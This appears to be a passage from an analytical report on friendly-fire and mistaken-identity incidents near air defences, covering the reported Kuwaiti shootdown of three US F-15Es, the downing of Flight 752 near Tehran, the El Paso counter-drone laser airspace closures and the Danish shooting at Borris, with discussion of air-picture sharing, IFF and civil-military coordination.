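Within days, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each US F-15, although "air defences" suggests missile batteries on the ground. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* attributes the account to a US official. The Greek news site Zougla says the newspaper had three sources who knew the early findings of the investigation, and that Reuters couldn't confirm the story independently. Central Command declined to comment.

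Both versions can be true, because fighters are part of a country's air defences. The Journal's version is more specific, and its sources claimed to know what the investigators had found. A Kuwaiti fighter is therefore the best available explanation, though it depends on unnamed people describing an inquiry that had only just begun.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed all three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. The listing rules out the Iranian claim as far as official American records go, but it doesn't identify the weapon. It is unclear whether the investigators have published their full findings.

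If a piloted fighter fired, the Kuwait case has little relevance to automated weapons on the ground, because no software chose the target or released the missiles on its own, and there was no gun that a blocked sector could have stopped from firing. The case is relevant to how forces identify aircraft and whether allies share what they know.

### Did separate air pictures make the loss likely?

American controllers presumably knew that the three jets were American, but the argument about separate air pictures is that this information did not reach the Kuwaitis. If the Kuwaitis had their own radars and displays, without the American identifications, the F-15Es would have appeared there as three unidentified tracks. Drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and according to Antena 3's summary of the Journal's report, Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when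 they appeared on radar. The pilot would then have acted on a wrong identification or without any identification.

The supposition in the middle of this argument is its weak point, because no published account describes which tracks the two countries exchanged or what the Kuwaiti pilot could see in the cockpit. American forces have operated from Kuwait for decades, and the Tornado that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003 was flying to a Kuwaiti base, so the two countries probably exchanged some tracks. The exchange may have been slow or patchy in the first days of the war.

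"Likely" also needs some care. By 3 March, according to Central Command's commander, about 200 fighters had taken part and carried out 2,000 strikes. If separate air pictures had made a shootdown likely on any given flight, Kuwait's forces would have hit many more aircraft. But a small risk adds up. Suppose that 2,000 flights passed within reach of Kuwaiti forces and that each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending in a mistaken attack. The chance of at least one such attack would be

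1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about one in three.

Separate air pictures could make a loss fairly likely over a campaign, even if almost every flight returned safely. That is a reason to fix the exchange of data before a war starts, but it doesn't explain why the mistake happened on that morning.

Sharing tracks also gets harder as more countries join. If every force exchanges tracks directly with every other, n forces need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 1 link for two forces and 15 for six. A single common picture would need only one connection for each force. Companies that sell command systems have an interest in this solution. That isn't a reason to reject it, but a mistake in a common picture reaches every force. A jet wrongly labelled as a missile would look hostile to six air forces instead of one, and each might treat the others' agreement as confirmation.

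The Gettysburg case shows that a shared picture is not enough to prevent friendly fire. The cruiser and the two jets it fired at belonged to the same navy and used the same data network, so they had most of the connections that the Americans and Kuwaitis are supposed to have lacked. The cruiser still fired because those connections were faulty and its crew didn't know it. Allies need a shared picture that also shows when part of it has stopped working.

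### The case for operator error

A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in an interview quoted by NDTV, that he found the incident "perplexing". He said a pilot on an air defence mission should begin by querying the other aircraft's transponder, and that American jets broadcast a code that identifies them to allied forces as friendly. It isn't known whether the F-15Es had their IFF transponders switched on. He thought this shouldn't have mattered, because a missing reply is no reason to attack an aircraft that is flying along without showing hostile intent. He also thought it "pretty hard" to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft.

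The circumstances give this some support. It was daylight, so a pilot who was close enough could have checked by eye. The pilot also fired three times, at three aircraft, and could have reconsidered before the second and third missiles. On this view, the lack of a shared picture is irrelevant, since allied pilots have procedures because the picture may be wrong, and a pilot who followed them would have held fire.

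But the former pilot was describing how such a mission should go, and he knew no more about this engagement than other outsiders did. Air-to-air missiles can hit aircraft that are far too distant for a pilot to recognise by eye, and the published reports don't give the range of the shots. Iran also flies fighters with two engines and two tails. If a controller on the ground had already declared the jets hostile, the pilot may have been ordered to attack and had little reason to question the order. If the jets were flying together, a single misidentification would have applied to all of them, so the three shots are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem.

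The two explanations are also compatible. A poor air picture may have left the pilot to decide what the three aircraft were, and the pilot may then have decided badly. Who was more at fault depends on who first called the jets hostile, whether the fighter sent an IFF query, what came back, and what rules of engagement Kuwait had issued that morning. Investigators should have been able to establish these facts. If the pilot queried the jets and ignored a correct reply, the fault was mainly the pilot's. If a controller ordered the attack based on three unlabelled tracks, the fault lay mainly with the air picture and the people who ran it.

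The American crews went back to flying. About a month later, a surface-to-air missile hit one of the pilots' jets during a mission over Iran, and he again survived, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

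## Civilian aircraft near air defences: Flight 752 and the Texas laser incidents

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. In September 2025 Danish soldiers who thought they were shooting at a drone may have shot at a passenger plane. In February 2026 the US aviation regulator closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, reportedly because the Pentagon wanted to use an anti-drone laser near the airport before the regulator had assessed the risk. Airline crews seldom know where the weapons are, so their safety depends on arrangements between military and civil authorities.

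### How civilian flights stay clear of air defences

Airliners mostly fly along published routes, at heights that air traffic controllers assign, so a missile crew that knows the routes can expect harmless traffic there. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a report by a team of Canadian government experts, notes that some countries with older missile systems mark the civilian routes on the radar display by hand. But an enemy can also fly along a published route, and an airliner may leave one to avoid a storm.

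An airliner also carries a transponder, which answers radar queries with a code and the aircraft's height. This works much like military IFF, but the two aren't always compatible. Russian IFF equipment may send its queries in a different radio band from the one civilian transponders use, so a crew with that equipment could query an airliner with a working transponder and get no answer.

A government can also close airspace or warn airlines about it, usually with a NOTAM (notice to airmen), a standard message about hazards to flight. Under international guidance, governments should issue the NOTAM early enough for airlines to plan another route. Closing the airspace means losing flights, but it protects airliners even if a missile crew's radar is wrong and its judgment poor, because the crew has no airliner to mistake for a threat.

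All of this requires the military and the civil aviation authority to talk to each other, because air traffic controllers know which aircraft are about to take off, and the military knows where its launchers are and how nervous their crews may be.

C-RAM's "do not engage" sector can partly replace an airspace closure. The sector moves with the aircraft, so an airport can stay open beside the gun, as Kabul's did in 2021. The sector could also replace transponders for a gun that fires only at projectiles, but a missile unit that has to shoot at hostile aircraft still needs to know which aircraft are civilian.

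The blocked sector can't replace coordination, because the software can't protect an airliner that is still on the runway or that the radars haven't found. It also can't replace a warning to airlines, which may then decide not to fly. A crew could cover some of these gaps by permanently blocking fire along published departure routes, whether or not the radar shows an aircraft there.

### Forty-three seconds near Tehran

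At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops, in retaliation for the American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the Americans to hit back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert.

A unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force responsible for defending Iran's regime, shot down Flight 752. The unit had arrived west of Tehran around midnight with an SA-15 (Tor-M1), a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. The timeline below comes from Global Affairs Canada, which took most of the times from Iran's reports and found no reason to doubt them.

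| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:51 | The airliner's crew ask to start the engines |
| 05:54 | The request reaches the centre that coordinates civil and military flights |
| 05:55 | The crew receive clearance to start |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The missile operator classifies the airliner as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report the target, according to Iran |
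| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, told reporters three days later that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had 10 seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the operator took 43 seconds, 20 of them after the attempted call. The full 43 seconds is a little less than the Patriot crew had in 2003 before they fired on the Tornado. The operator may have felt he had only 10 seconds because launchers like his are usually an enemy's first target.

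### A screen turned by 105 degrees

Iran blamed the mistake on a launcher whose display didn't match the real compass directions. According to its final report of March 2021, as quoted by World of Aviation, nobody had adjusted the system's direction after the unit moved. An airliner flying west from the airport therefore looked like a target "approaching Tehran from the southwest at a relatively low altitude". The final report put the error at 105 degrees. An earlier Iranian report put it at 107, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020).

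A simple calculation shows what such an error does. Bearings run clockwise from north, so east is 90 degrees, south is 180 and west is 270. Suppose the airliner is 10 kilometres southeast of the launcher, at a bearing of 135 degrees, and flying northwest on a course of 315 degrees. These positions are invented, but they roughly match the published description. The display adds 105 degrees to both figures:

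- displayed bearing: 135 + 105 = 240 degrees, or roughly southwest
- displayed course: 315 + 105 − 360 = 60 degrees, or roughly northeast

The operator sees an object coming from the direction of Iraq and heading towards his launcher and Tehran beyond it. The displayed position is

2 × 10 × sin(105°/2) ≈ 16 kilometres

from the real one.

A blocked sector would probably not have protected the airliner. Even if air traffic control had sent the airliner's true position to the launcher, and the software had blocked fire at a bearing of 135 degrees, the operator would have been aiming at 240 degrees on his display, well outside the sector. The missile would still have flown towards the airliner.

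The error rotated the whole picture around the launcher but left distances, speeds and heights unchanged. Experts consulted by Global Affairs Canada thought the operator should still have been able to see an airliner's speed and climb, which would differ from those of an incoming cruise missile. They were less certain how precisely this launcher showed height. Its main screen probably showed unidentified objects as plain icons that did not indicate size. The operator may also have been watching an assigned sector that he thought faced Iraq, which would have given him a reason to treat anything in it as an attack.

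Comparing the launcher's screen with the airport's radar would have exposed the error as soon as both showed the same airliner, and nine airliners had left the airport that morning before Flight 752. Global Affairs Canada concluded that the unit's superiors should have noticed the mismatch and very likely missed several chances to correct it.

Iran answered that there had been no time to notice the error. It claimed that moving the launcher 100 metres at 04:54 had introduced the error, and that the launcher had then been on standby until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The Canadian team found this hard to believe. A unit on the highest alert had little reason to leave its radar idle for more than an hour, and launchers of this kind don't normally need realigning after such a short drive. The error could more plausibly have arisen if the vehicle had come to the site on a trailer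 with its power off.

One point favours Iran's version. Four airliners took off between the reported move and Flight 752 and would have appeared to come from the same wrong direction, yet the operator fired at none of them. If the radar was idle, he never saw them. In the Canadian version, he probably asked his superiors about them and learned that they were civilian, but nobody wondered why airliners from Tehran's airport seemed to be arriving from Iraq. That could have happened on a hectic night, but Iran had released no record of such calls by the time the Canadian team reported.

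### The unanswered call and the decision to fire

Iranian procedure required the operator to report a target to a coordination centre and wait for approval before firing. According to Iran's final report, he tried to do so, but the message didn't get through and the centre's recordings contain no trace of it. Global Affairs Canada couldn't confirm that he had made the call. Hajizadeh had suggested that the network was clogged or jammed. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the radio channels or the people answering them were overloaded.

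Overload would have been easy to foresee, because every unit reports more often during a high alert. A network with little spare capacity is therefore most likely to fail when crews most need an answer. The team criticised Iran for not explaining whether the unit had a second way to reach its superiors.

The operator then fired without receiving an answer. Unlike C-RAM's gun, the launcher evidently needed no outside signal to fire, so the requirement for approval was only a rule that the operator could break. Letting launchers fire independently has a military purpose, because an enemy could otherwise disable all of them at once by cutting the link, but it was much more dangerous beside a working international airport.

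The operator had other ways to check the target, though it isn't known which he tried. The SA-15 can carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. The system normally has a crew of three or four, but Iran's report discussed only the operator. Inexperience may not explain the error, since the Canadian team had unconfirmed information that he could have been an instructor on the system.

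The SA-15 steers its missile by radio all the way to the target, so its operator could probably have stopped the first missile during its 17-second flight by cutting off the guidance. An Iron Dome crew saved an Israeli F-15 in a similar way in 2021. But the SA-15 operator saw that the first missile hadn't destroyed the target and fired again 30 seconds later. He had to decide separately to fire the second missile, but as on the Gettysburg, this gave no protection.

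The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made a different kind of mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system located the airliner correctly and recorded it climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But the US Navy's investigation found that members of the crew had reported it descending towards the ship, and that one had associated it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the crew expected an air attack. A more accurate radar wouldn't have helped, but a second check of the airliner's height before the captain decided might have. International guidance on military activity near civilian flights grew out of this loss, and Global Affairs Canada pointed out that Iran therefore knew the danger at first hand.

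### Why the airspace stayed open

Iran relied on one measure to protect flights leaving Tehran. From about 4 a.m., the military had to clear each flight before the crew could start the engines. Iran's *Factual Report* of July 2020 records that the Air Defense Coordination Center cleared Flight 752 about 20 minutes before the launcher operator fired. Officers at the centre therefore knew that an airliner was about to leave, but this could help a launcher crew only if somebody passed the information on, and Iran hasn't shown that anyone did.

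The Iranian military had rated the risk of mistaken identity as "very high" for flights crossing the border with Iraq, "high" on four air routes in the west, and "low" for flights leaving Tehran. It argued that controllers would have too little time to redirect aircraft near the border if the Americans attacked. Controllers stopped using the western routes at about 05:15, three hours after Iran's own attack. The formal notices came out at 09:19 and 10:23, after Flight 752 had crashed.

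Global Affairs Canada rejected this reasoning, because nobody could have predicted where or when the Americans would strike. The assessment also seems to have given too little weight to Iran's own launchers, some of which the IRGC had put under the flight paths of Tehran's international airport. A missile crew is most likely to mistake an airliner for an attacker when the airliner is near its launcher.

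Iran could perhaps have argued that closing the airspace before 2 a.m. would have warned the Americans of the attack. That argument no longer applied once the missiles had landed, and Flight 752 took off more than four hours later. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) lists the continued civilian flights during those hours among the main questions the board wanted Iran to answer. A closure from midnight until Flight 752's departure would have affected 21 arrivals and 9 other departures at the airport, plus aircraft passing overhead.

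At 03:40 Tehran time, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred American airlines from Iranian airspace around Tehran because of the potential for "miscalculation or misidentification". The notice applied only to American carriers, and Ukraine's aviation authority wasn't on the distribution list. Iran's final report suggested that the Ukrainian airline should have followed events on social media, but acknowledged that no other airline flying from Tehran that day had imposed its own restrictions.

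### What Iran's report left out

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and workers bulldozed the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it properly. Iran's final report treated the military's decisions as outside the scope of a civil investigation. AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021) noted that the report covered the causes in two paragraphs. Ukraine called it "a cynical attempt to hide (the) true causes", and Canada complained that it contained no hard facts or evidence.

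Both governments had lost citizens, and Canada was preparing to demand compensation, so neither was neutral. Even so, Global Affairs Canada found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack or ordered the operator to fire at an airliner, and it accepted that he had probably mistaken the aircraft for a hostile target. It mainly criticised Iran for explaining the operator's errors but not why his training, crew and superiors hadn't prevented them.

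That complaint is convincing. Iran's military repeated its risk assessment with the operator's errors included, and again concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly and that no further precautions had been necessary. Someone who accepts that conclusion has no reason to close the airspace next time. The Canadian team's work was also limited, because only Iran had the launcher's recordings. The team could judge whether a 105-degree error was plausible but couldn't measure it. By 2021 an Iranian prosecutor had announced charges against 10 officials without naming them.

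### The laser beside El Paso airport

The FAA closed the airspace over El Paso late on 10 February 2026, citing "special security reasons". The order halted all flights up to 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres) within 10 miles of the airport and was meant to last 10 days. AVweb's *FAA Lifts El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026) reports that the FAA had designated the area "national defense airspace" and warned that the government might use deadly force against aircraft that posed an imminent threat. The FAA lifted the closure the next morning, after eight or nine hours.

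Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) reported for CNN, in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*, that several government and airline sources blamed the closure on plans to use a high-energy laser designed to shoot down drones. The Pentagon had been testing the laser in more remote areas. Its officials were due to meet the FAA on 20 February to review the danger to civilian flights, but the Pentagon wanted to use the laser near El Paso sooner. The closure would have expired the day after the meeting, which fits this account well. Fort Bliss, a large Army base, and its airfield lie just north of the civilian airport.

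Dreier (2026), in *Flights resume at El Paso airport as FAA lifts temporary closure order*, relayed a New York Times report that the FAA had asked for 24 hours to assess the risk and warned that it would otherwise have to close the airspace. The airport handles about 100 flights a day, so a 10-day closure would have stopped about 1,000, whereas waiting a day to use the laser would not have stopped any.

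The Trump administration gave another explanation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote that the FAA and the military had acted against a drone that a Mexican drug cartel had flown across the border, and that "the threat has been neutralized". This doesn't explain the closure very well, because drone incursions along the border were frequent and hadn't normally closed airports. General Gregory Guillot, as head of the military command that defends North America, had told the Senate in 2024 that there were more than 1,000 a month. Mexico's president had no information about drones at the border.

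The two explanations may partly describe the same events. According to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed US official said that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, use the laser, and that the agency had shot down a suspected cartel drone earlier that week. The drone now appeared to have been a shiny plastic party balloon. If this account is right, officials may have believed there had been an incursion when they announced it, and someone had used the laser before the FAA finished assessing it. CNN's sources couldn't establish whether the military had gone ahead with using it on the night of the closure.

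The FAA may have been worried about military drones as well as the laser. According to an industry official whom the agency had briefed, the military had been flying its own drones against the cartels from a base near the airport without sharing information about them (Langford, Birenbaum and Nguyen, 2026, *Texas U.S. Senator Ted Cruz reacts to brief FAA closure*). The official said the FAA couldn't predict where the drones would be. Without that information, controllers can't keep airliners away from them, whether or not anyone fires a laser.

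The closure kept airliners away from the laser, but the FAA had coordinated it poorly too. It didn't tell the White House, the city or the airport in advance. El Paso's mayor, Renard Johnson, said medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away, and that surgical equipment for the city's hospitals didn't arrive. Airlines cancelled 14 flights before normal flying resumed.

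Laser light covers 1,500 metres in five millionths of a second, so an aircraft can't fly into the path of a shot already on its way, as it can with a gun. The operator can also switch the beam off at once. But any part of the beam that misses continues in a straight line and can injure or dazzle a pilot well beyond the distance at which it could damage a drone. A moving blocked sector would suit such a weapon, since software tracking airliners could cut the beam whenever it came too close to one. It is unclear whether the laser at El Paso had this safeguard. Even if it did, the FAA would have needed time to find out how well it worked.

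### A second closure and new rules

The dispute continued after the airport reopened. In early March, Ding (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* that laser use had led the FAA to close airspace in Texas twice within a month. A laser reportedly shot down a US government drone in Texas in February, which may have prompted the second closure.

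If that report is right, the case resembles Israel's loss of its own Skylark drones more than it resembles Flight 752, because one part of a government was flying a drone that another part didn't recognise. A blocked sector could have protected the drone if its operators had shared its position with the laser's crew. Without that kind of sharing, a crew may also not know about a police helicopter.

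In March, the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the laser together in New Mexico, so the regulator could see what the beam could do to aircraft before anyone used it beside an airport again. Such tests can establish how far away the beam is dangerous and whether it shuts off in time, but not whether a crew on the border will call the right air traffic controller before firing.

In June, a New Mexico congressman proposed amendments that would require the Pentagon to report on how it had coordinated with other agencies before the closure, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026).

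Next, the transport, defence and homeland security departments jointly banned unauthorised drones along the border from 16 October, according to Lopez (2026) in *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border*. The ban extends 1.15 miles (one nautical mile) north of the border and up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground, according to Gallegos (2026) in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*.

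A ban like this makes identification easier because it removes hobbyists' and survey companies' drones from the strip, leaving fewer innocent drones to mistake for a cartel's. It is also far less disruptive than closing an airport. But balloons will still drift across the border, and government drones with permission to fly will still look like any others unless the laser's operators know where they are. The ban also does not stop a laser beam from travelling above 400 feet.

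### Forty-three shots at Borris

Danish soldiers fired 43 shots into the sky at Borris, a military training area in western Denmark, on 28 September 2025. Unexplained drones had appeared over Danish and Norwegian sites in the days before, and the soldiers believed they were shooting at another one. The Defence Command said the shooting happened at 8:20 p.m., about 10 minutes after a commercial flight had passed over. The chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, said "no shots were fired at a manned aircraft".

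sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports that the Danish broadcaster TV2 found evidence that the shooting happened earlier. A resident of the village sent a message at 8:09 saying "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". Another witness said he had called the police at 8:15 to report gunfire. Flight-tracking data show a Widerøe passenger plane bound for Billund airport directly over the area between 8:06 and 8:07, at 2,800 metres.

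The message is strong evidence against the official time, because nobody could have written at 8:09 about shots fired at 8:20. Soldiers could have fired twice, but the Defence Command described only one shooting. The message is weaker evidence about the target, because it records what a villager thought he had seen and gives only the latest time the shots could have started. At an assumed 130 metres per second, the plane would have been about 16 kilometres away by 8:09, two minutes after passing overhead. The soldiers can hardly have been shooting at it then, but they may well have been if they fired at 8:07. The resident and his wife remembered an object with flashing lights passing over shortly before the shots, which favours the earlier time.

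The mistake would have been easy to make by eye. The plane, a Dash 8-400, has a wingspan of about 28 metres, so at 2,800 metres it looks as wide as a one-metre drone 100 metres away. It also seems to cross the sky as fast as that drone would at about 5 metres per second. A person who sees only lights against a dark sky can't tell a large, fast, distant aircraft from a small, slow, near one. They could tell the difference by using radar, which measures distance, or by calling the controllers at Billund.

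The shots may not have been able to reach the plane, because a rifle bullet fired steeply upwards loses most of its speed well before 2,800 metres. A heavier weapon could have been more dangerous. Experts also warned that bullets that miss could kill people up to five miles away. After TV2's report, the defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, asked the Defence Command to review the new information. In July 2026 the police were still investigating, with radar data, photographs and video that should help to establish the time.
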